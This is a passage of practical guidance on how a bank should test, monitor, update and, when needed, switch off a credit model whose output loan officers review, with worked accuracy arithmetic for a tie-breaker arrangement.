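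The bank should decide in advance which results would lead it to change the arrangement. Otherwise it will be tempted to explain away bad ones. It also needs to avoid reacting to chance variation. If each monthly check has a 5% risk of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the risk of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. Repeating the check on fresh files before acting on a bad result removes most of that risk.

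What to change depends on which kind of output people handle badly:

- If officers accept more wrong output and use no more right output, the bank can ask for their judgment first, or withhold recommendations on the types of file where the model is weak.
- If they reject more right output, it should show fewer alerts or give the model more say.
- If officers with the model do worse than the model alone, the bank should compare their results with a tie-breaker arrangement, or with letting the model decide where the law allows it.
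- If officers with the model do worse than officers without it, the bank should stop showing its output until it knows why.

A model update calls for a new test even if the new version is better. With independent errors and equally good officers, the tie-breaker arrangement beats the model alone only if

officers' odds of being right > √(model's odds of being right).

At 90% accuracy, the model's odds of being right are 9 to 1, and officers need odds of 3 to 1 for the tie-breaker arrangement to beat the model alone. That is the 75% threshold worked out earlier, and the bank's officers pass it at 80%. If an update raises the model's accuracy to 95%, its odds become 19 to 1 and officers need to be about 81% accurate. The arrangement would then be right on 94.4% of files, compared with 95% for the model alone. The second reading would cause more errors than it prevents, even though the officers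 are as accurate as before.

An update can also change which cases the model gets wrong. Officers who have learned to doubt the old model on seasonal businesses may keep overruling the new one there, and miss its new mistakes on salaried borrowers. Before the switch, the bank should run both versions on the same archived files and tell officers where the answers differ. It should then run the new version on current files without showing officers the answers, and repeat at least a small pilot. If an outside company supplies the model, the contract should forbid it from changing the version without notice.

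Changes in the borrowers or the economy can make a model less accurate even when the model itself hasn't been updated, so the bank should repeat the comparison on a fixed schedule too. It also needs a way to switch the model off quickly. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends practising the shutdown and recording how long it takes. The drill would also show whether enough officers can still handle the day's files without the model.
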